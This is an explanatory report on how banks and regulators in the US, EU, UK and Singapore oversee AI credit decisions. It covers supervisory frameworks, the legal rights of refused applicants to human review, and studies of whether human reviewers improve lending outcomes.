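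The same goes for shutdown. National Law Review stresses that an AI system can run normally in the technical sense while it takes harmful actions. An outage alarm would not detect this. When a person does stop the system, the lender needs a substitute. A policy of reverting to manual processing can be hard to staff. At 20 minutes an application, 2,000 applications need about 89 underwriters, each working a seven-and-a-half-hour shift. An older scorecard could take over the clear cases, but in the bureau example it would make the same mistake as the new model because it would use the same blank histories. In that case, the right fallback is to tell applicants that they must wait.

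Suppose nobody stops it in time and the lender wrongly refuses 500 people. The OCC suggests identifying everyone affected, assessing the harm to each person and independently verifying that the work is complete, according to Legal 500. To identify those affected, the lender needs records of which applications the system scored with blank histories. Assessing each person's harm keeps the lender from sending everyone the same apology. Someone who reapplied a week later lost little, whereas someone who borrowed $5,000 elsewhere at 30% instead of 20% is paying about $500 a year extra. To verify completion, a person outside the lending team can compare the list of people contacted with the system's logs.

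Logs also allow a stricter check on agents. Crowell & Moring advises institutions to consider whether they can compare what a system did with what it was permitted to do. An auditor can also test the controls directly, by feeding the circuit breaker a simulated bad block or asking who can use the kill switch at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

If a vendor runs the system, the bank remains accountable for it but may lack the access to do any of this. Its contract should therefore require notice of material model changes and give the bank the right to test, restrict and stop the service. Mayer Brown also suggest defining in the contract what the agent is authorised to do. A customer-service agent, for example, might be allowed to answer account queries and book appointments but not to waive fees or issue refunds. For higher-risk uses, they say the parties can limit contractual remedies to material breaches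 but still require the vendor to report every action outside the agreed scope. Reports of harmless unauthorised actions are useful because they may be the first sign that the agent could take a harmful one.

### How a state examination deepens

The CSBS, the state regulators' association, gives examiners a sequence of steps for deciding how far to take an examination. National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* describes the steps.

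An examiner begins with the Core Examiner Guide, which has scoping questions about how the institution uses AI and a list of documents to request for checking the answers. Core procedures then cover governance and oversight, the inventory of AI uses, and generative or other emerging AI. The guide also refers the examiner to further material. A separate work program gives more guidance on applying the guide, and supplements for nonbanks cover vendor risk, model risk and consumer protection. An optional worksheet helps the examiner rate a single use of AI and judge whether it needs additional review.

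If a state-licensed lender uses AI only to summarise internal meetings, and its inventory and policies confirm this, an examiner could reasonably stop after the core procedures. If another state-licensed lender buys instant loan decisions from a vendor, its examiner would have reason to rate that use on the worksheet, then turn to all three supplements and ask who tested the model, which contract terms cover changes, and whether refused applicants receive accurate reasons. According to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026), the CSBS singles out agentic and third-party AI for heightened scrutiny, so a vendor's agent would attract attention on both counts.

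A staged examination saves effort, but it depends on accurate first answers. A lender that doesn't know its loan software contains AI will say in good faith that it uses none. The document request should therefore include vendor contracts and product descriptions, even when the lender's AI inventory is empty.

On 4 November 2026, the day the OCC published its own framework, Alabama's State Banking Department wrote to the chief executives of state-chartered banks and trust companies about how it will use the sequence. From 2027, its examiners will draw on the CSBS material in scheduled examinations, and may widen an examination depending on the institution's size, complexity, risk profile and adoption of AI. The letter creates no new reporting duties or supervisory requirements, according to a National Law Review report. It does recommend that institutions assess their governance, policies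 and inventories against the CSBS scoping areas before an examination.

### The force of the US documents

That recommendation differs from the federal position, since the OCC's framework creates no new requirements and the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners may still refer to the framework in upcoming examinations, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), so a national bank will want its existing files to contain answers to the questions. Steptoe suggests having risk assessments, limits on autonomous actions, test results, override procedures and incident records ready.

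According to Quartz, the agencies said that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow SR 26-2, the April 2026 guidance on model risk management. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, though the OCC notes that it may also be relevant to smaller ones with significant model risk. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a conventional credit-scoring model at a large bank but not an AI agent that gathers an applicant's payslips and decides whether to lend.

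The CSBS calls its framework a "discretionary tool", and each state agency decides how much of it to adopt. Some states have published their own expectations. Michigan's financial regulator said in January 2026 that it will expect the firms it regulates to maintain a written AI program, and Connecticut's Department of Banking said in September that it plans to review AI systems and their governance, according to Legal 500. A lender licensed in several states should check each state's expectations before assuming that nothing is required.

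### When weak review becomes a formal finding

Examiners can tell a bank to correct a deficiency by issuing a formal finding called a matter requiring attention (MRA). Since 2 November 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation have applied a new standard for MRAs, which Crowell & Moring summarise. An MRA now requires either an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law or regulation, or an imprudent practice that meets the rule's criteria for material financial risk. A possible future violation of law is not enough, but a practice that meets the financial-risk criteria can support an MRA before any violation or loss has happened. The Federal Reserve has addressed its own examiners' use of MRAs in a separate statement.

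If underwriters at three banks all confirm the AI's refusals in about 20 seconds without opening the file, human review is equally weak at each bank, but the results could still differ.

At the first bank, refusal notices give reasons that played no part in the decisions. This violates the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so the examiner can cite the bank for it.

The second bank's notices are accurate, but its underwriters are just as quick to confirm the AI's approvals, and the system has been underestimating defaults across a $4 billion portfolio. The examiner may be able to show an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk, even though the losses have not yet occurred.

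The third bank runs a small programme of emergency loans, like the one that SR 26-2's materiality test could miss. Its notices are accurate, and refusing good borrowers costs it little. Unless the examiner finds some other violation, the weak review probably doesn't support an MRA. The examiner can still raise a concern, and a sensible bank would act on it, but the people it wrongly refused depend on the bank choosing to do so.

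Departing from the OCC's framework is not by itself grounds for an MRA, but following it does not excuse a bank that breaks the law. A bank whose human review is criticised should first find out which kind of problem the examiner has found.

### Singapore and the European Banking Authority

Breaching guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore is not an offence and brings no civil penalty, but the authority may consider how well a firm observes them when it assesses the firm's overall risk. A Singapore bank that ignores a guideline on human oversight can therefore expect that to count against it, whereas the US agencies have disclaimed that consequence for SR 26-2.

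In its November 2025 draft on AI risk management, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed a 12-month transition period, starting when it issues the final guidelines. The final text may phase in requirements on different dates, so firms will need to confirm with the authority which requirements apply to them and when. The OCC's framework, by contrast, has no compliance date because it sets no requirements for banks.

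The European Banking Authority's head of digital finance was more specific than either, calling for human checks at several points in an AI credit assessment. A check at the end may not be enough. For example, one AI tool might read an applicant's payslips, a second work out what the applicant can afford, and a third recommend a loan. If the first tool reads a monthly income of $3,800 as $5,800, the other two can work correctly and still produce a recommendation for a loan the applicant cannot repay. The underwriter at the end sees an income, a budget and a recommendation that all agree, whereas a person who compares the income with the payslip would catch the mistake at once.

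Having people check every step of every application would cancel most of the savings from automation. A lender could instead have them review only doubtful cases, such as payslips that don't match bank deposits, at the steps where an unnoticed error would affect everything that follows. The call for several checks was made in a press interview and is not binding, unlike the European legislation on credit decisions.

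Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that other officials consider human checks on individual outputs an inadequate way to manage generative AI. These officials, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process. The two approaches can work together. In the payslip example, an underwriter who answers only for the final recommendation has no reason to question the income figure. Making someone responsible for the whole process would give that person a strong reason to add a check there.

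### Whether non-binding guidance is enough

The American Bankers Association, the industry's main US lobby group, told the White House in October 2025 that banks' existing compliance regime covers nearly all the risks of AI (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform*, 2025). It asked Congress to avoid duplicative or inconsistent requirements and favoured voluntary standards and certification for AI suppliers. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May 2026 that banks rely on existing frameworks to guide their use of AI (The Daily Record, 2026).

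There is a strong case for light oversight of low-risk AI. Suppose a small bank has 60 AI uses, 50 of which are drafting and note-taking tools that cannot affect a customer's account. If each of those 50 needed 40 hours of independent testing, the work would take 2,000 hours, roughly one employee's working year. Those hours would be far more useful for testing the other ten. Flexible principles also stay relevant longer than detailed rules, and people who spoke to The Daily Record were concerned that formal guidance could soon be out of date.

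The association's argument is weaker for systems with more authority. Its example of existing coverage was the guidance on model risk management, but six months later the agencies revised that guidance and left out generative and agentic AI. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, complains that bankers now have to work out how to handle agentic AI themselves. It also cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, which is less alarming than it sounds because hardly anyone was using generative AI in 2021.

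Guidance on vendors has a similar gap. According to National Law Review, the federal agencies avoided AI-specific advice in their 2023 guidance on third parties, and their proposed replacement is also broad. It says the CSBS framework helps fill the gap, "even if imperfect". The OCC's framework has since addressed some of the same issues for national banks. Crowell & Moring cites an October Reuters report that all three federal banking agencies were asking banks about their AI controls.

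An examiner's questions can lead a bank to improve its controls without any new rule, particularly if the bank would rather fix a weakness than argue about it. If the bank resists, the OCC can still insist on correction when the bank's AI causes a clear legal violation or threatens material losses. But if weak review leaves a few thousand people a year without loans they should have had, and the bank has broken no law, there may be no requirement that an examiner can enforce.

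## When the law requires that a person can step in

Supervisory guidance leaves a wrongly refused borrower dependent on the lender's willingness to reconsider. Legislation can give the borrower a right to demand it. Three legal duties often get confused here:

- **Overseeing the system.** The lender must have people who watch the AI and can stop it or set aside its output. This duty protects customers in general, and no single customer has to ask for it.
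- **Reviewing a decision on request.** A person must look again at one customer's case because that customer asked.
- **Giving reasons.** The lender must tell the customer why it refused. Software can write and send the reasons without anyone reading them.

A lender can meet one of these three duties and breach another. It might monitor its AI system well but have nobody to answer a refused applicant, or it might give accurate reasons for every refusal but never let a person reopen one. EU law contains all three duties, although the duty to monitor does not yet bind lenders that use AI to score credit. US federal credit law contains only the duty to give reasons.

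### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A score that only sets the order in which underwriters open applications would normally fall outside Article 22, because underwriters still make every decision.

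Although Article 22 is worded as a right, European data protection authorities and the EU's Court of Justice treat it as a prohibition. A lender therefore needs one of three exceptions before it automates refusals, whether or not any applicant objects:

1. The automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
2. EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
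3. The person has given explicit consent.

Lenders mostly rely on the first and third, necessity and consent. "Necessary" means more than convenient. A lender that receives 3,000 small-loan applications a day and promises an answer within a minute can fairly argue that it couldn't offer the product any other way, but a private bank that receives four a day can't. Consent has to be freely given, which is doubtful if the only alternative is no loan. A lender can strengthen its position by offering a slower manual review to anyone who declines the automated one.

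A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must also provide safeguards. At a minimum, these must allow the applicant to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If the lender relies on a law that authorises the decision, the safeguards come from that law. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health, religion or trade union membership. Lenders that analyse bank transactions can trigger these conditions unintentionally, since a current account may show pharmacy bills, church donations and union dues.

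Other articles of the GDPR entitle people to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision. The Court of Justice held in its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet ruling that this information must explain the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. A lender normally has one month to act on a request for an explanation or human intervention.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

Article 22 stops applying once a person has a real part in the decision, so an applicant gets none of its safeguards if an underwriter reads a score and a file before refusing them. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) on consumer credit fills much of that gap. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023).

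Article 18(8) of the directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", even if the automated part is small. The consumer may then demand human intervention. This means that the lender must clearly explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision, and that the consumer may give their own point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the loan decision. A lender that refuses an application must say so without delay, disclose any automated processing, and tell the applicant about the right to a human assessment and how to contest the result.

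A bank that only explains its decision to customers who ask, as some in the ECB's workshops did, provides one component of the three.

Reviewing refusals only on request takes far less staff time than reviewing all of them. Suppose the lender with 3,000 applications a day refuses 1,200 of them, 3% of those applicants ask for a review, and each review takes 25 minutes. The 36 reviews would take 15 hours, or two underwriters, but would leave the other 1,164 refusals unexamined. Reviewing all 1,200 would take 500 hours, or about 67 underwriters.

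The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000. It excludes mortgages and business loans, so a self-employed plumber can use Article 18(8) for a €5,000 holiday loan but not for a €5,000 loan to buy a work van. For the van loan, Article 22 is still the main protection. The directive doesn't specify the reviewer's qualifications or require that the reviewer had no part in the refusal.

### The AI Act and its delayed duties

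The EU's AI Act regulates the system itself, regardless of who makes the final decision. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes AI intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. Annex III systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt from the high-risk class, but not if they profile individuals, which credit scoring does almost by definition.

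Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that built the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a bank that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using high-risk AI to make or assist decisions about them. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

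Neither article gives a refused applicant the right to have the decision reviewed. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation of the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so for consumer loans the right to an explanation will usually come from the new directive.

Lenders do not yet have to comply with Articles 14 and 26. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law often called the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems, which include credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the same new date. Bans already in force, including the one on social scoring, still apply.

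It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. An applicant could argue that it already does, because it sits outside the chapter that contains the high-risk duties. A lender could answer that a credit model becomes "high-risk" only under classification rules that start in December 2027. The lender probably has the better argument, but the dispute matters little while the GDPR and the directive require explanations anyway.

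The delay may last longer for models already in use. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments also clarified the grace period in Article 111(2), which exempts most high-risk systems already on the market or in use when the duties begin until their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore launch a credit model in November 2027 and use it for years without having to comply with Articles 14 and 26, provided it does not change the design significantly. This gives banks an incentive to keep old models they would otherwise improve.

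The credit entry in Annex III excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. A model that flags stolen cards is therefore exempt from the duties that will apply to credit models, unless it falls under another entry. The GDPR has no equivalent exclusion. If software alone freezes someone's account on suspicion of fraud and this stops them paying rent, Article 22 can apply. National law may authorise automated fraud monitoring under the second exception, but that law must include its own safeguards. A bank would be unwise to reuse its fraud score to set interest rates, since it would then be using the score to evaluate creditworthiness.

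### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, including a near-identical Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at TLT, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A UK lender may now automate loan decisions under the ordinary rules for using personal data, provided the safeguards are in place. It no longer has to show that automation is necessary or that the applicant consented.

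Tighter rules remain for sensitive data. A lender may base a significant automated decision wholly or partly on such data only if the person has explicitly consented to all the processing involved, or if the decision both serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. An automated refusal based on payments to a clinic would probably meet neither condition.

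For other significant decisions, Article 22C requires the lender to tell the person about the decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards are close to the EU's. The practical difference is that the lender can automate the decision without first finding an exception.

The safeguards apply to favourable decisions as well as adverse ones, because Article 22A covers any decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. The parallel rules for law enforcement cover only decisions with an adverse effect. An applicant who saw 7% interest advertised but was approved by software at 19% could reasonably use Article 22C to contest the rate.

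All of this depends on whether a decision is "based solely on automated processing", which the Act defines as having "no meaningful human involvement" without defining "meaningful". Whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The government can specify when involvement counts as meaningful through regulations that Parliament must approve. On 31 March 2026, the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened a consultation on updated guidance.

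Another part of section 80 suggests how demanding the test is. For the intelligence services, Parliament used a different phrase, "entirely automated", which applies only if a human has no opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. An intelligence agency can therefore avoid that label by giving an official the chance to intervene. Parliament set a higher standard for everyone else, so a lender that gives an employee a "reject" button that is never used has a weak case for meeting it. *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for public bodies by LOTI, London's local-government technology office, and the law firm Shoosmiths, similarly says that review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture.

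### Federal and state law in the United States

US federal credit law gives applicants no general right to have a person review an automated refusal. It requires lenders to give the reasons for an adverse action and lets consumers dispute errors in their credit bureau files, but a computer may make the decision and issue the notice. Any right to human review comes from state law or the lender's policy.

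Colorado has gone furthest with *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, which replaced a 2024 AI law that never took effect. The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 and covers financial and lending services. A lender must comply if an automated output is more than a trivial factor in a decision about a consumer and affects the outcome. A tool that only summarises payslips for an underwriter does not meet this test, but it probably would if it added "likely to repay".

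After an adverse outcome, the lender has 30 days to describe the decision, the technology's part in it and the consumer's rights. The consumer may correct wrong facts, though not scores or predictions, and may request "meaningful human review" to the extent commercially reasonable. Colorado defines that phrase in more detail than the EU or the UK. The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, change or override the decision
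- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training for the task
- avoid defaulting to the system's output
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it.

Colorado's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that a company that declines to provide a review must support its decision with specific evidence. Relevant factors include the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified staff. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* describes the October draft, which would have given companies 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to complete the review. Lenders should check those periods against the adopted text.

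Banks cannot assume that federal supervision exempts them. Colorado's 2024 law would have treated banks and credit unions as compliant if they were subject to examination under equivalent standards. Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act* explains that the new law drops this exemption and has no general exclusion for firms or data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. The new law does exclude technology used for fraud prevention and money-laundering controls, so Colorado gives no right to human review of a fraud hold.

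Under Colorado's statute, a federal adverse action notice meets the disclosure duty only if it also satisfies Colorado's requirements. A standard federal notice does not mention the right to human review, so a lender that wants to send a single letter will have to add to it. Cooley also suggests that lenders can use their existing notices, which is broader than the statute allows.

Enforcement is uncertain. Elon Musk's xAI has challenged the law in federal court, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that the attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. The company has until 17 December, 28 days after the adoption of the rules, to file that motion, and it may not file at all. Only the attorney general can enforce the new disclosure and review rights, because the law gives consumers no right to sue over them. The legislature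 budgeted $46,190 for this work in 2026–27, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Even if the law survives in court, the state may never act against a small lender that ignores a few requests.

California's rules on automated decisions also apply to businesses from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, compares the two states. California's rules cover lending and generally require a business either to let people opt out of automated decisions or to offer an appeal to a person who can overturn them. But they apply only if the technology substantially replaces human decision-making, and only to firms above certain size thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million.

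California's rules also have little effect on consumer loans. They are based on the California Consumer Privacy Act, which exempts personal information subject to Gramm-Leach-Bliley, including most of what a person submits when applying for a household loan. The exemption applies to data rather than to banks, so it doesn't cover a bank's hiring software. Gramm-Leach-Bliley also doesn't protect people who borrow for business, so a Californian plumber may have a stronger claim to an appeal over a loan for a work van than over a holiday loan, at least for data outside the state's separate exemption for credit reports. In the EU, the Consumer Credit Directive has the opposite effect, giving the stronger claim to people who borrow for personal use.

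### Whether adding a reviewer takes a decision outside Article 22

Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Lenders sometimes argue that it does not apply to them because an employee confirms every refusal. This is correct if the employee really makes the decision, as when an underwriter reads the application and bank statements, treats the score as one factor among several and can approve the loan whatever the score.

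Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a firm cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. The person reviewing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. An employee who sees only "Decline, 557" on a screen cannot consider that data. If the lender's policy forbids approval below 560, the employee also has no authority to change the decision, however carefully they read the file.

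Human review that starts only after a refusal has been sent is a safeguard Article 22 requires, so it is not evidence that the decision falls outside the article. If a lender refers only borderline scores to underwriters, refusals below that range are still solely automated, however good the underwriters are.

Article 22 can also affect a lender that has a real reviewer, because it can apply to the credit bureau's score. The Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling that a bureau's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

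Under the GDPR, the lender must be able to demonstrate compliance, so it needs evidence of what its reviewers do. Records of which documents a reviewer opened, and of cases in which the reviewer went against the score, are much stronger evidence than a job description, which won't be enough on its own.

Even if a lender successfully argues that a decision was not fully automated, it gains less than it used to, because several of the newer laws are not limited to fully automated decisions.

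| Law | What brings a loan decision within it | Effect of adding a genuine reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision rests solely on automated processing | Takes the decision outside |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | No meaningful human involvement | Takes the decision outside |
| California's rules | The output substantially replaces human decision-making | Takes the decision outside |
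| Consumer Credit Directive | The assessment involves automated processing | None |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | The system is intended for credit scoring | None |
| Colorado | The output materially influences the decision | None by itself |

BCLP's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that human review of each output gives a company no categorical exemption. The October draft would have presumed that a score was influential if the decision-maker saw it and the decision agreed with it. A company could have rebutted that presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial primary evidence. Under that approach, human review would help a lender only if it made the score nearly irrelevant, which would leave the lender little reason to keep paying for the score.

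When the argument succeeds, applicants have no right under Article 22 to contest a refusal, even if the underwriter misread the file. The directive restores that right for consumer loans in the EU. In the UK, an applicant cannot rely on Article 22C if an underwriter refuses them after a careful but mistaken reading.

### One refused loan in Germany, the UK and Colorado

Suppose that in January 2027 a freelance translator applies online for a loan of 5,000 in local currency. She earns about 2,900 a month from a dozen clients, but the lender's software counts only regular salary payments and puts her income at 400. It rejects her application within seconds, and no employee sees it.

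| | Germany | United Kingdom | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lender must tell her | That it refused, that it used automated processing, and how to contest the result | Information about the automated decision | Its reasons under federal law, plus Colorado's disclosures within 30 days |
| Explanation of the assessment | Yes, including its logic and its effect on the decision | Yes, though Article 22C does not list the contents | The main reasons and the technology's role |
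| Correction of the income figure | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not of the score itself |
| Review by a person | Yes | Yes | Yes, if commercially reasonable |
| If the lender ignores her | Complaint to a data protection authority, or court | Complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office, or court | Complaint to the attorney general, whose power to enforce depends on the xAI case |

In Germany she has two overlapping legal routes to human review. Article 22 covers the refusal because it was fully automated, and the consumer credit directive covers it because it involved an assessment of consumer credit. A directive applies to lenders through national law, so her letter should cite the German implementing provisions, though member states have little room to depart from the directive's text. She can send her invoices, ask how the software arrived at 400, and require the lender to review both the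 assessment and the refusal. If the lender had put an underwriter in charge of the decision, she could rely only on the consumer credit rules.

In the UK she can demand much the same thing, but only under Article 22C. The lender's best defence would be that an employee was meaningfully involved in the decision, but no employee was in this case.

In Colorado the lender could try to decline the review as commercially unreasonable, but it would struggle to find evidence for that. If an underwriter costs $45 an hour and needs 20 minutes to read a year of bank statements, the review costs $15, which is small compared with the interest on a $5,000 loan. But if the lender doesn't answer, the applicant cannot sue under the new law. If the lender had refused the loan in December 2026, she would have had only her federal rights.

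An applicant refused credit in California would probably have no appeal under the state's rules because of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley exemption. In a state with no such law, she would receive a statement of reasons for the same refusal. If the reason given was "insufficient income", she might work out what had happened and call the lender, which would be free to tell her to apply again.

None of these laws entitles her to the loan. A reviewer may accept the 2,900 and still refuse her because her other debts are too high. A lender that operates in all three places could use one process for everyone. It would give every refused applicant the unconditional review that EU law requires for consumer loans, and choose reviewers who meet Colorado's definition. The process would then differ between places mainly in the wording and timing of the letters.

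## Whether human review makes these decisions better

Human review does not necessarily produce a better decision. A reviewer might notice that the software misread an applicant's income, but might also confirm the refusal without examining it or approve a loan the applicant cannot repay. In studies at lenders and in online experiments, reviewers have changed accuracy only modestly on average. They help most when they have information the model lacks, and they have not reliably prevented discrimination.

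### Why a good model is hard to improve on

Suppose a model recommends approval or refusal for 1,000 applicants and is wrong about 50 of them. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors corrects 20 decisions. If the reviewer also overrides 2% of the 950 correct recommendations, that adds 19 new errors. The lender pays for 1,000 reviews and ends up with 49 wrong decisions instead of 50.

More generally, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of correct ones that the reviewer overrides. Review reduces the number of errors only if

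*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If a model is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one to correct more decisions than they spoil. If an update cuts the model's error rate to 2%, the figure rises to 49. With the same override rates as before, the reviewer would now correct 8 decisions and spoil about 20.

The formula gives every error the same weight, although some errors do more harm than others. A lender that loses $9,000 on a default and earns $600 on a repaid loan saves as much by preventing one default as it loses by refusing 15 borrowers who would have repaid. That comparison leaves out the harm to the borrowers, so it makes sense to count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately.

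Automation bias lowers *c*. Agreeing with the software is quick, and a reviewer who agrees can blame it if the loan goes bad. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people pay less attention as the AI improves, because they gain less from checking it. A very accurate AI can then lead to worse joint decisions than a mediocre one.

The opposite failing is unwarranted distrust, which researchers call algorithm aversion. It raises *f* because reviewers reject sound recommendations in favour of their own judgement. One person can have both failings, accepting wrong recommendations that fit their expectations and rejecting correct ones that don't.

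Early experiments were discouraging. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to estimate the risk that borrowers would default, with the help of a model's estimate. The participants were poor at judging how accurate the model was, or how accurate they were themselves. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Those experiments used AI systems that are now several years old, and Green and Chen's participants were not lenders.

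### Accuracy at real lenders

Field experiments give a more mixed picture. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. A scoring company, Credit2B, used a neural network to recommend a credit limit for each customer. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for moving the limit up or down, with instructions to use it for expertise and private information. Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among customers of the suppliers with the slider. (Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.)

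Most of the gain came from customers that were private companies with no social media accounts, about which little was public. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones that used social media. Suppliers with the slider did worse on customers that many suppliers were competing for, but they also won more orders, so they may have knowingly accepted some risk to make sales. Suppliers without the slider could often depart from the recommended limit too, so the experiment compares more discretion with less and does not show what would happen if a lender allowed none.

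Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large US car lender that randomly sent about 2 million loan applications either to an automated system, launched in 2013, or to human underwriters. Among the 140,000 resulting loans, the automated ones were 10.2% more profitable and 6.8% less likely to default. Their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher on average, which helps explain the higher profit but not the lower default rate, since higher interest makes a loan harder to repay.

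The underwriters' incentives explain part of the gap. Lenders compete for each car loan, and this lender required an exception and a higher interest rate when risky borrowers wanted more than 125% of the car's value. An underwriter keen to win the business could get around this rule by offering a risky borrower a good rate on a loan just under the limit. Among loans just under the limit, the automated ones had a default rate 8 percentage points lower after three years than those handled by underwriters.

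The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse than the software on riskier and more complex ones. This casts doubt on some lenders' practice of automating the easy cases and referring the hard ones to underwriters. However, the experiment replaced the software with a person, so it didn't test how well people do when they review the software's recommendation.

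Automated lending decisions can also get worse when the economy changes. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compared US car loans just above and just below the credit scores at which particular lenders switch from mostly human to mostly automated underwriting. Borrowers on either side of these cutoffs are much alike, and before the Covid-19 pandemic they defaulted at similar rates. After the pandemic began, the automated loans defaulted more often. Khoei attributes this to the models having been trained on a calmer economy, while human underwriters responded to the changed conditions by lending less and for shorter periods. Lenders also raised interest rates on the automated loans, which may account for some of the extra defaults.

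Khoei found that lenders using both automated and human underwriting shifted only a little more work to people during the pandemic, because their underwriters were already busy and hiring was slow. A bank that wants to rely on underwriters in the next shock has to employ them before it happens.

*The Power of Disagreement* describes a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together and outperformed what either did alone. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from correcting a fairly small set of mistakes. Too much disagreement, however, made decisions worse.

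Lu also said that the joint decisions reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. Few studies can measure wrongful refusals, because a lender learns within a year or two which of its approvals were mistakes but rarely finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid.

### When the reviewer knows more than the model

The closest match to a bank's human-in-the-loop process comes from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,490 loans the company approved in 2024. An AI model recommended approval or refusal, along with an amount, interest rate and term. A randomly assigned loan officer then interviewed the applicant online for about half an hour and made the final decision.

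The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans the officers approved. On average, the officers also lent more than the AI recommended, for longer, and at a lower interest rate (14.5% rather than 18.2%).

The officers' decisions hardly changed profit, and the paper is inconsistent about whether they raised or lowered it. Its introduction reports a positive average contribution from the officers, but its detailed results show an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan, against an estimated 13,377 on the AI's terms. The officers did better on 52% of the loans, but a few very bad loans pulled their average down. The estimate assumes that borrowers would have drawn and repaid proportionate amounts under the AI's terms, so a gap this small means little. The officers made a much bigger difference to the borrowers, many of whom would have been refused without them.

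The officers' contribution varied with what they learned and the conditions they worked in. The table shows some of the results converted into percentage points of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Officer's contribution to profit, compared with other loans |
|---|---|
| Borrower's family is willing to help repay | +0.86 |
| Officer records an explanation for a lawsuit | +0.60 |
| Officer writes long comments | +0.52 |
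| Officer decides in the last working hour on a Friday | −0.63 |
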